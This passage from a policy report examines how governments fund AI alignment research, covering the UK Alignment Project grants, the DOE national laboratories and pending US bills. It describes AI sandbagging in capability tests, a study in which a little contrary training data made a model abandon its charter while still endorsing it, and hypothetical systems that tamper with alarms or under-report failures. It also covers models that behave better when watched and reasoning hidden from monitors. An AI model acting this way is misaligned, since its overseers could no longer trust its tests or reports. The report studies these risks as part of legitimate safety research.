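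Most of the projects are less than a year old, but some have already led to papers, including the alternative to debate that came from outside theorists. Another paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), applies mechanism design to AI systems whose abilities and preferences are unknown. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people will reveal what they know, as bidders do in a well-designed auction.

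In the simplest version, a user wants the AI to choose an action a as close as possible to the best action θ. The user's loss is (a − θ)². The AI has a bias b and would rather choose θ + b. For example, an AI purchasing agent might know that an office needs £100 of supplies but prefer to spend £120. The user can test the agent's abilities before deciding what it may do.

The key assumption is that an AI can hide an ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, but can't fake an ability it lacks. If more capable systems are also less biased, the user can give more freedom to systems that do well in the test. More capable systems then gain by showing what they can do, and less capable ones can't imitate them. The user does as well as if they had known each system's abilities and bias from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, the user would want to restrict them,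 so they would pretend to be weaker. Testing then achieves nothing, and the best policy is to give every system the same permissions.

AI companies already use test results to decide how widely to release a model, so it would be useful to know which case applies, but the paper doesn't settle that. Dirk Bergemann and colleagues call it preliminary and its setting oversimplified. The fund did reach people whom a ministry would struggle to hire, such as Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who hold named chairs at Yale and MIT. Andrew Koh, at Columbia, is also affiliated with Google DeepMind, so the money did not go only to newcomers.

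The most useful result so far may be a negative one about alignment midtraining, in which developers train a model on many documents about how it ought to behave before they train it to act as an assistant. They hope the model will absorb general principles and apply them in situations that its later training didn't cover. A funded team, mostly at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, built a test around a fictional trading company (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*). A model had to choose a crew for each voyage, either by following a charter with seven rules or by taking the cheapest crew.

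The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the experiment but replaced 164 (2%) of the practice examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter. This second model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as the first.

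Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the practice examples also carried over poorly. The large model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. A different model, trained with reinforcement learning, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A fictional shipping office is very different from a commercial chatbot, but the result gives developers a specific reason to check whether small amounts of bad data can undo this kind of training.

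### The second round

In February 2026, the government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both said that a second round would open that summer. In March, the fund's website still had a notice telling applicants to expect it. By August, AISI had changed the notice to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It did not give a reason or name a replacement.

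Meanwhile, the people who ran the first round had begun to leave. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the founding of Resolution, then called Sequent, on 15 June. The departures would have made a second round harder to run, since the same team had been helping applicants with their proposals. This explanation is plausible, but AISI has not confirmed it, and a budget decision or a change of priorities could have had the same effect. The further £120 million that the government announced in October would pay for four rounds of the original size if ministers chose to spend it that way.

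Other money was available, but for different work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes AISI's Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects such as cyber-attacks and misuse. The fund opened in March 2025, before the Alignment Project existed, so it can hardly be the Project's successor. ARIA's funding in autumn 2026 was unlikely to suit, for example, an economist with an idea about sandbagging, because it was for projects that combine AI with mathematical verification to defend computer systems. It offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

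Resolution plans to use a small budget within its grant from Coefficient Giving to fund alignment researchers elsewhere and shared services for the field. Some of the people who used to award the government's alignment grants may therefore help distribute this philanthropic money.

### What a grant costs beside an in-house researcher

Sixty grants from £27 million average £450,000 each, but the projects vary widely, and the Canadian grants are worth only about £90,000 for their first year. Comparing this average with the cost of hiring requires some assumptions. The table compares a senior researcher at a government institute with a postdoctoral researcher at a British university, and all its figures are illustrative.

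| Cost per year | Government researcher | University postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £110,000 | £45,000 |
| Employer's pension and tax contributions | £44,000 | £15,000 |
| Management, buildings and support | £36,000 | £50,000 |
| Compute | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Total | £230,000 | £150,000 |

On these assumptions, £450,000 pays for about two years of a government researcher's time or three years of a postdoc's. The gap depends mostly on salary, so it matters most for theorists, who need little computing power. If each researcher used £300,000 of compute a year, the annual totals would be £490,000 for the government researcher and £410,000 for the postdoc, a fairly small saving. A postdoc also has less experience, so the comparison overstates the grant's advantage. But the grant also brings some attention from the postdoc's professor, whose salary the university may already pay.

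The £27 million doesn't include the time that staff and applicants spend on the competition. If AISI's staff spent three days on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, the work would take one person more than a year. Applicants lose more time than that. About 740 of them got nothing, and if each spent only two days on the form, together they lost six to seven working years of research. A government that hires researchers also rejects people, but it can keep a researcher for several years without making them apply again.

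Dividing AISI's budget by its headcount, as people sometimes do to show that in-house research is expensive, overstates the cost per researcher. AISI has £66 million a year and 100 or so technical staff, which gives £660,000 per person, nearly 50% more than the average grant. But the budget also covers computing, outside contracts, model testing and staff who aren't researchers. If it also includes the £15 million or more that AISI reports in grants, the calculation counts money for outside researchers as a cost of in-house ones. Subtracting the grants lowers the figure to about £510,000. The headcount is also a minimum, so the figure could be lower still.

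The calculation also leaves out some costs, since AISI's annual budget may not include the public computing facilities it uses. A proper comparison would need the full cost of one in-house alignment team and a list of what it produced. Even then, it would be hard to compare the value of working papers with that of a repaired theorem.

### Evidence from medical research

Governments have paid for medical research both in-house and by outside researchers for decades. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, spends over 80% of its budget of about $48 billion on outside research, mostly through competitive grants to universities. It spends about 11%, or more than $5 billion a year, on its own laboratories, which employ nearly 6,000 scientists.

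AISI's balance is close to the reverse, with a little under a quarter of its budget going to outside research if its grants come out of its £66 million. But the NIH share is a weak guide to what AISI should do. NIH can draw on thousands of university laboratories that already know how to study cancer or malaria, whereas many of the academics who could contribute to alignment have yet to start working on it. AISI also spends much of its budget testing models, which has no close equivalent at NIH. The 11% itself came from history and politics rather than any experiment to find the best share. The NIH example supports only a modest conclusion, that an agency can rely mainly on outsiders and still find it worthwhile to keep a large staff of its own scientists.

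There is better evidence on how to pay researchers. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two groups of life scientists at American universities. The first was 73 researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI funds people rather than specific projects. It appointed these researchers for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and typically relied on NIH grants, which were shorter, paid for projects defined in advance and were hard to renew after a failure.

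Azoulay and his colleagues couldn't assign scientists to HHMI at random, so they compared how the output of HHMI researchers and prize winners changed after the HHMI appointments. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI researchers. HHMI support increased the number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number among the 1% most cited by an estimated 96%. The HHMI researchers also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

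HHMI may have chosen people who were about to do well anyway, for reasons that don't show up in a publication record. It also gave them more money, which may explain part of the difference. Citations are a poor measure of alignment research too, because a widely cited method may still fail on the model that matters most. Still, the gap at the top is large, and the longer and freer support probably explains some of it.

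The study doesn't establish a case for in-house research, though some people might cite it that way because employees usually have more security than grantees. Both groups worked in universities, so it compares two ways of supporting academics. HHMI did formally employ its researchers, but it left them in their own laboratories, with few duties to it beyond their science. A government job can be secure and still leave little time for research, as Irving's did at AISI.

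The study is more of a challenge to how AISI gives grants. The Alignment Project pays most recipients monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, and its Canadian partners committed to only one year at first. These terms protect public money, but they look more like the NIH grants in the study than like HHMI's appointments. AISI could offer a few strong researchers five years of support without hiring them. Ministers would have to accept that some of these researchers would produce nothing useful, and that AI could change a lot in five years.

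### Frontier models and scattered results

Outside researchers usually can't examine the most advanced models from the inside. The Alignment Project's credits can pay for computing power and for queries to commercial models, but a researcher who wants to change how a model is trained generally has to use an open one. In the midtraining study, Baines and colleagues trained a fairly large open model from an early stage, which was enough to expose a weakness in the general method. But they warn that their procedure probably doesn't match what leading companies do, and they ask for more transparency so that someone can check whether it does.

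The objection has little force for theory, since neither Bergemann and colleagues nor the theorists who worked on debate needed a model. It is a serious problem for experiments on a company's own training methods, but government employment solves it only if the company gives the government access. A grantee could also work with a company or with AISI on that part of a project. The case for outside funding is therefore strongest where researchers can make progress with mathematics or open models, which includes much of what the Alignment Project supports.

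The other common complaint is that nobody will combine the results of 60 projects in a dozen disciplines. For example, LawZero wants to build systems with as little agency as possible, while the economists assume an agent with preferences and study how to manage it. Progress on one does not obviously help the other. Supporters can reply that funders need a diverse portfolio because they don't know which approach will work. AISI's Alignment Team also had a plan for connecting at least some of the results, since it had broken its safety case into separate problems for specialists to solve.

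That reply was more convincing when the team was still at AISI. Someone has to notice when an economist in Connecticut has supplied one of the 20 missing pieces of a safety case, and several of the people best placed to do that now work at Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling its grant to Resolution "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". If Resolution meets the conditions for the full amount, one organisation will receive more than four times what the Alignment Project shared among 60. A government that worries about scattered results could likewise give a large, long grant to a single outside institute, but it would then depend much more on that institute being right.

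## The case for using the national laboratories

If the US government wanted to make a large, long-term commitment to one institute, it could use one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, several of which date from the Second World War, instead of founding a new one. Supporters want the department to fund alignment research at the laboratories alongside their existing work. Since 2024, members of Congress have introduced several bills that would bring AI safety research or testing to the department, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

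### How a DOE laboratory works

At 16 of the 17 laboratories, the government owns the facilities and a contractor employs the staff. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, and the University of Tennessee runs Oak Ridge in partnership with Battelle, a research nonprofit. Federal employees run the remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

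Federal procurement rules classify the 16 laboratories as "federally funded research and development centers". An agency can sponsor one to meet a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The sponsor commits for up to five years at a time and is supposed to check before each renewal that it still needs the centre. The laboratory has access to government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not bid against companies for government work.

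Sponsors nearly always renew their agreements with the laboratories. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006 and has belonged to both partnerships that have run it since. When the second partnership took over in 2018, most of the staff stayed and continued the same work.

Most of a laboratory's money comes from programmes in Washington that each fund one subject. A fusion programme's manager, for example, agrees a plan with the laboratory and pays for the scientists' time. Other agencies can buy work too. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, could pay Livermore to study deceptive models, though its small budget would not buy much.

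A laboratory's director can also spend part of the budget on ideas from the laboratory's own scientists. The limit is about 6% at most laboratories and 7% at the three that design nuclear weapons. At a laboratory with $2 billion a year, 6% is $120 million, 12 times CAISSI's budget. These projects have to serve the department's missions and usually end within three years, so the money is better for starting a line of research than sustaining one.

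Companies can share a project with a laboratory under the kind of joint research agreement that NIST made with OpenMined, and keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. They can also pay the full cost of work that the laboratory does for them, or apply for time on the department's shared facilities, such as supercomputers and particle accelerators, which is usually free if they publish what they find. An AI developer could in principle lend a laboratory an unreleased model under a joint agreement, but it is not required to.

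### What supporters see in the laboratories

Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate energy committee in 2024, argued that using the existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save public money and time, according to Utility Dive. A new institute would need years to match their buildings and computers. The laboratories also have a legal duty to work in the public interest.

The laboratories also offer long careers. A scientist can stay for decades without joining the civil service or competing for a professorship, and the contractor sets pay outside the federal scale. An alignment team there could work on one problem for longer than most grants last. However, if the programme in Washington stops paying for a topic, the laboratory will usually move its scientists to other work.

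The weapons laboratories have long experience with a problem that resembles alignment. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, yet every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have to assess whether its warheads would still work. Their scientists base the assessment on simulations, small experiments and records of old tests. For each critical step in a detonation, they estimate the margin between expected performance and the point of failure, then divide it by their uncertainty. If a part needs to deliver at least 50 units of energy and is expected to deliver 80, the margin is 30. An uncertainty of 10 gives a comfortable ratio of 3, but an uncertainty of 40 gives a ratio of 0.75, which is too low to rely on the part.

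Writing a safety case for a highly capable AI model is difficult for the same reason as certifying a nuclear warhead, because the worst failures cannot be tested safely. Los Alamos and Livermore have more than 30 years of practice at making arguments under this constraint and having them challenged, since each laboratory reviews the other's work. But a model, unlike a warhead, might recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test, so the laboratories could probably contribute more to the structure of a safety case than to the evidence about what a model is trying to do.

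### FASST and the Department of Energy AI Act

In July 2024, the Department of Energy published a plan called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology, or FASST. All 17 laboratories would help build what the department hoped would be the world's most powerful AI systems for science. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) focuses mostly on uses such as new batteries, electricity grids and fusion. It adds that researchers would use the same machines to study how AI systems behave at large scale and to promote safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy.

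Six days earlier, Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski had introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* to give the plan a legal basis. The bill defined alignment as a field of safety research that "aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions". It would have required the department to set up research on "AI risks, reliability, safety, trustworthiness, and alignment" within three years. It would also have required the department to classify AI risks, including a model's ability to deceive its operator and to act on its own in ways that conflict with human intentions. No other bill has proposed as clear a mandate for alignment research at the department.

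The bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years for the whole programme, including supercomputers, datasets and scientific models, and reserved none of it for alignment. At least eight new AI centres at the laboratories would have received at least $30 million a year each, together at least a tenth of the total. The department would also have had to hire and train at least 500 researchers across all AI subjects. If alignment had received 1% of the money, it would have had $24 million a year, a little more than AISI reports giving in grants. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorisation only permits spending.

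In November 2024, the energy committee sent an amended bill to the full Senate. The U.S. Congress' amended *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) kept the definition of alignment and the instruction to research it, but dropped the $2.4 billion and the guaranteed sums for the centres. A House version would have authorised $300 million a year. According to the entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and proposals, *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), the House version covered explainability, verification and control but did not mention alignment. Universities, nonprofits and companies could have received the money as well as laboratories, so the bill could have funded some outside research of the kind the Alignment Project supports. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

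### The 2025 and 2026 bills

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would bar developers from releasing their most advanced models unless they took part in a DOE testing programme. The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about two and a half times what Meta used for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. A developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign that both parties still wanted to address the biggest risks, even as the White House warned against regulation.

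The most valuable part of the bill for alignment research is probably the requirement that developers hand over, on request, their code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. With these, a researcher could check whether a few bad examples had undone a real company's training, as in the study by Baines and colleagues. But the bill would give this material to a testing programme, and it mentions neither alignment research nor the national laboratories. The closest provision to a research requirement is an instruction to develop containment protocols and ways to reduce the risks that testing reveals.

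The testers would look for scheming, which the bill defines as behaviour intended to deceive a system's designers or operators, such as hiding its capabilities or trying to avoid being shut down. They would also look for loss of control, which the bill defines much more loosely, to include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that wrote four paragraphs when its user asked for three would count. The department would have to narrow this definition before the number of incidents could be useful.

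The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce committee the day it was introduced. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, listed no further action.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill in July 2026. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would set up a seven-year testing programme with yearly reports to Congress, but it covers only risks related to nuclear weapons and materials. Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of government were already evaluating such risks, and the bill would give the work a formal team. It also gives the laboratories a definite role, which the earlier bill did not. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), they would test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear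 information, get around their own safeguards, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. Only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to take part.

Tests for deception could be useful to alignment researchers, and the laboratories know far more than any AI company about which nuclear information is dangerous. But the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* would not pay anyone to make models less deceptive. The bill went to the House science committee, and its page on the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker (AIP, 2026) listed only its introduction in August.

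Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what they would do about AI. Each bill has a Democratic sponsor who could argue for a new version. A new version would compete with a plan to write the Commerce Department's centre into law. The House science committee has already advanced a bill to do this, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June. If Congress had just given Commerce a permanent testing centre, it might see less need for a second one at DOE. It could still give DOE the research, which the 2025 and 2026 bills both left out.

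### AI safety and security work at the laboratories now

The laboratories already do some AI safety work without a new law, mostly on security. Livermore and the department's cybersecurity office built a testbed called Mjölnir for the energy industry. An electricity company can upload a model it wants to use on its grid, attack it, and see how easily an outsider could manipulate it or extract private data. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, users can compare several models this way and learn which is most robust and by how much. These tests are mostly about attackers, but an alignment researcher would also want to know whether a grid model rewarded for preventing power cuts had learned to under-report them.

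Oak Ridge opened its Center for AI Security Research in 2023. The centre studies weaknesses in AI systems used for cybersecurity, biometric identification, geographic intelligence and preventing nuclear proliferation. Its early partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. It could reasonably study hidden behaviour in models, the subject of AISI's poisoning study, although it was founded to protect AI systems from adversaries and people from the misuse of AI. Oak Ridge's newer AI unit, the subject of FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*, is an institute that works on cooling, power supply and grid connections for data centres. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has also worked with Anthropic on safeguards against nuclear misuse.

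Some laboratory scientists publish research closer to alignment. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Livermore examined whether more computing power would stop image classifiers from being fooled by changes too slight for most people to notice. Their best model resisted 74% of attacks on a standard test, three percentage points above the previous record. They predicted that larger models would improve only slowly and level off at about 90%. People did no better than that, because some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. The study shows that a laboratory can support careful research on a known weakness of AI, though it tested classifiers on small pictures and did not examine a model's goals.

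### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The Department of Energy's main AI programme is now the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) groups the programme's challenges under energy, nuclear science, national security, advanced technology and health, with no separate theme for AI safety.

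Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, said at a November 2026 event that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk, a co-host. He listed their fields as energy, physical sciences, national security, space, health and biology. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, as Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*.

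The last awards of the first year went to 12 larger projects, which share $159 million, and six smaller ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes nine of the larger projects, on a fusion device, RNA structures, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth extraction, enzymes, microchips for extreme conditions, particle accelerators and quantum computing. None of the nine is about alignment or interpretability. The larger awards average about $13 million, so three average-sized ones would cost more than the Alignment Project spent on 60 grants.

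None of the 297 projects is known to be about alignment or interpretability, but short descriptions and lists of fields are not enough to rule one out. Researchers on a fusion project might well study when to trust their model, and a project under national security might test models for hidden behaviour. Alignment is not, however, one of the programme's stated aims. Genesis is a poor guide to what the laboratories would do with alignment money, since universities lead six of the nine projects and laboratories lead only two.

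A project led by Lawrence Berkeley could give the laboratory a practical reason to study alignment. The project is building an AI platform that will design and run particle accelerators autonomously across several laboratories. If developers rewarded such a system for keeping the beam running, it might learn to raise the threshold at which an alarm stops the machine, much as a coding assistant can learn to tamper with the checks on its code. The laboratory would own the accelerator and the logs, and would probably have the right to change the system's training. Its researchers could therefore study the problem directly on a real industrial system, which few alignment researchers elsewhere can do.

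### The sceptics' case

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who now works on computing infrastructure for AI, left a DOE laboratory partly because he thought the department's computing plans were drifting away from the technology industry. When the department asked for comments on FASST, he replied in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* that it was joining too late. The department used to set the direction of high-performance computing and could persuade manufacturers to build what it needed. By 2024, four customers accounted for almost half of the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue in one quarter, and each bought more than the department's computing programmes could.

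Lockwood also thinks the laboratories are too slow. The department asked for bids for Frontier, Oak Ridge's flagship supercomputer, in 2018, and the machine first appeared in the world rankings in June 2022. xAI and Nvidia took less than three weeks to go from the first rack of a machine on that scale to its first job. Laboratory scientists advance by publishing papers and winning grants, while engineers at AI companies advance by improving products, so an engineer with a customer's deadline has little reason to help a scientist write a paper.

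Lockwood's figures are a strong argument against asking the laboratories to compete with AI companies at building large general models. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 54 days, and he estimates that Frontier would have needed three to six months to do the same, during which it could have done no other science. The department has since moved closer to the industry's way of working. In October 2025, it announced a machine for Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia processors, which it would build with companies that share the investment.

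Alignment experiments usually need much less computing than this. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. Baines and colleagues trained one with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about their charter, which took nearly 300,000 times less computing. By Lockwood's estimate for Frontier, a thousand training runs of that size would take less than a day in theory, though small jobs use such a machine less efficiently. The laboratories' computers are therefore adequate for many experiments on open models, but an outside team could ask for the same computer time without moving to a laboratory.

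Expertise is a bigger problem. In their bill, Manchin and Murkowski credited the laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers with decades of experience in computing and machine learning. But the department uses the same figure for all its laboratory scientists, most of whom work on subjects such as materials, particle physics, nuclear weapons and energy. A specialist in simulating explosions may be good at quantifying uncertainty and still need a year or two to learn how language models work. Lockwood suggests that AI experts from outside government should help decide who gets computer time, so that it doesn't go to ideas that people in the field already know to be flawed. The same advice would apply to a new alignment programme.

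Scientific AI could also take priority over alignment research whenever the two conflicted. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues, including two Livermore scientists, used Frontier to train a model that does more of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out. This is a promising way to get more ability from a small model, but it could also remove the written reasoning that testers now check for deception. A laboratory can sensibly do both kinds of work, but if its sponsor judges it by scientific productivity, the alignment team will have a weaker claim on staff and computers. Zhang reports that Gil has already had to dispute claims that Genesis is taking money from the department's other research.

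Lockwood is more hopeful about safety than about the rest of FASST. He points out that the department has decades of experience keeping public trust in nuclear fission, which has both civilian and military uses, and he calls a partnership with industry on safe and trustworthy AI "a key area of promise". He thinks the department would have to accept a supporting role, because AI companies have their own missions and don't need its money. Alignment may suit that role fairly well. A company has little use for a slower copy of its model, but it might value a secure place where independent scientists could look for the model's faults.

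### How the laboratories entered genetics

Supporters can answer the point about expertise with the Human Genome Project. In 1986, Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's office for health and environmental research, proposed that the department lead an effort to read the entire human genetic code. Many biologists thought this was a strange job for a department that built nuclear weapons, and David Botstein, a prominent geneticist, mocked it as a programme for unemployed bomb-makers.

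The laboratories had more to offer than critics supposed. The Department of Energy and its predecessors had studied how radiation damages genes since the 1940s, partly to understand how the atomic bombs had affected survivors. Scientists at Los Alamos had invented a cell-sorting machine, which they and colleagues at Livermore later used to separate chromosomes. Los Alamos also kept one of the first computer collections of DNA sequences, which became the public database GenBank in 1982.

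The department spent $10.7 million on the project in 1988. NIH, which had been cautious at first, spent $17.2 million that year and became the larger partner when the project formally began in 1990. Three laboratories worked on the genome separately until 1997, when the department combined their efforts in a Joint Genome Institute to sequence DNA on an industrial scale. The institute sequenced three chromosomes, about 11% of the human genome.

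So the laboratories did enter a field that others dominated, and they produced results that biologists everywhere used. But they took about a decade to organise the work well, and most of the sequencing happened elsewhere. Their greatest contribution may have been starting early and pushing NIH to act. The task was also easier to manage than alignment would be, because everyone knew what a finished sequence would look like and could count the letters still missing.

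A laboratory interested in alignment could copy the first part of this story without waiting for Congress. Ten researchers at $500,000 a year each, including computing, would cost $5 million a year, about 4% of what the director of a $2 billion laboratory can spend on the staff's own ideas. They could begin by studying the AI systems that will run the laboratory's accelerators and comparing their findings with those of outside alignment researchers. After about three years, a programme in Washington would have to take over the funding, and the Genesis Mission does not yet have an obvious place for this work.

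## Whether government needs its own researchers to buy research and advise ministers

If a national laboratory started an alignment team with its director's money, an official in Washington would eventually have to decide whether the work deserved a permanent programme. Suppose the team reported a detector that caught 95% of a model's deceptive answers. The official should ask how the researchers obtained those answers. If they simply told the model to lie, the detector may have learned to recognise a model following that instruction, and it could miss one that had learned to deceive during training. Someone who has built such a detector would probably ask about this in the first meeting, but an official without that experience might repeat the 95% figure in a briefing for a minister.

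Supporters of in-house research think a government that does no research can't choose good projects, notice when one has gone wrong, or use the results. They therefore think in-house research is worth having even if the researchers discover little. American officials call a government that can do these things a "smart buyer", and British officials call it an "intelligent customer".

### The Bell Report and absorptive capacity

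In 1961, President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review how the government contracted for research. Bell's committee, which included the heads of the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, reported in April 1962. By then, nearly 80% of federal spending on research and development went to companies, universities and other outsiders.

The committee broadly approved of this. It worried more about the government's own laboratories, which were losing good scientists to the contractors. It thought an agency without strong scientists would end up letting outside advisers make its technical decisions. The committee recommended better pay for government scientists and more demanding work for the laboratories. Most of its members ran agencies that would gain from both, and they relied largely on their own experience, without comparing agencies that had kept their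 scientists with agencies that hadn't.

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's research produces inventions and also teaches its staff enough to recognise, understand and apply other people's. They tested this on data from about 1,700 business units of American manufacturers. Companies tended to do more of their own research where universities were an important source of new knowledge, but not where equipment suppliers were. A company needs its own scientists to use a university's results, because those results don't come ready to use as a supplier's knowledge does.

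The data covered companies' spending, not how well they learned, so the benefit is an inference. A ministry also doesn't have to turn knowledge into a product. But the distinction fits alignment research quite well. A set of tests like AgentHarm is more or less ready to use, while the theorem on prover-estimator debate is not. An adviser who read only a summary of the theorem might tell a minister that researchers now know how to train an honest AI. One who had worked on such proofs would ask whether ordinary training can find the estimator that the theorem requires.

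Cohen and Levinthal also thought an organisation couldn't buy this ability quickly by hiring consultants, because much of it comes from years of work on related problems. An organisation that stops doing research may not notice which outside results it is missing.

### Rothschild's customer and contractor

Lord Rothschild, a zoologist who had coordinated research at Shell, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in a 1971 report for the British government. He thought scientists had too much influence over which applied research the government paid for. He proposed that a department, as the customer, should say what it wanted and a contractor should do the work if it could, though he exempted basic research. In 1972 the government accepted most of the plan and moved part of three research councils' budgets to departments, which would then commission work from the councils.

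Rothschild's contractors included the government's own laboratories, so his argument was not against in-house research, though people sometimes read it that way. He wanted to separate ordering research from doing it, and to give each department a chief scientist to help with the ordering. He therefore agreed with Bell that the customer needs scientific expertise, but they differed on whether the people who order research should also do some.

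The plan worked poorly for medical research. Maurice Kogan and Mary Henkel, who studied it in the health department for several years, found that officials often couldn't specify the research they needed without first working it out with scientists. In 1981 the health departments returned the transferred money to the Medical Research Council. Rothschild's rule suits work that the customer can describe in advance, such as a test of a chatbot's safeguards, but much alignment research can't be described in advance.

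### What the Columbia investigators concluded

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a common example of the dangers of contracting out. In 1996 NASA gave much of the shuttle's daily operation to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA's own staff inspected less of the work directly and relied more on the contractor's data. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and hit Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

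While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers at Boeing, another contractor, estimated the damage with a program called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces of debris in Crater's test data. Boeing had also recently moved this kind of analysis from an experienced team in California to a newer one in Houston. Crater predicted that the foam could go through the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage.

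The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that years of staff cuts and outsourcing had stripped NASA of much of the hands-on knowledge it once used to oversee safety. The Board did not conclude that outsourcing caused the accident, and it also blamed tight budgets, schedule pressure, a habit of treating past success as proof of safety, and barriers that kept bad news from reaching managers. NASA's own engineers had been worried enough to ask for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. The Board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and left the contractors in place.

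This is good evidence that an agency can lose the ability to check its contractors. But NASA still had engineers who asked the right question, and they made no difference because managers didn't have to listen to them. A government could employ excellent alignment researchers and still get little from them if they had no way to reach decision-makers.

### AISI's researchers as buyers

AISI involved its researchers directly in buying research. In the Alignment Project, its fund for outside researchers, the project team matched each shortlisted applicant with a research sponsor suited to the proposal. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gave them four weeks to turn a short expression of interest into a full application. The sponsor advised on the project's aims, methods, risks and budget.

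In a hypothetical proposal for detecting sandbagging, the applicants plan to train a small model to answer badly unless the question contains a password, then test whether their method reveals what the model knows. A sponsor who had tried this might warn them that a password is an unusually simple way to hide an ability, and that the method may be detecting only the password. The applicants could then add a second model that had learned to underperform in some other way, which is much easier to do before the project begins than six months later.

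A sponsor can also become too fond of a proposal or favour ideas close to their own, which is the kind of influence that worried Rothschild. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that sponsors could not sit on the final assessment panel, to avoid "advocacy bias", and could not tell applicants the result. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions.

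The rule protected less than it appears to, because sponsors also judged the quality of the first-stage applications, and that stage eliminated far more of them than the final one did. The independent panel therefore mostly chose among ideas that AISI's researchers had already picked and helped to improve. If those researchers shared a blind spot, the panel had little chance to correct it. The winners ranged from economists to the builders of Scientist AI, which suggests that the researchers didn't simply fund their own approach. Still, a few outside reviewers at the first stage would have been a better safeguard.

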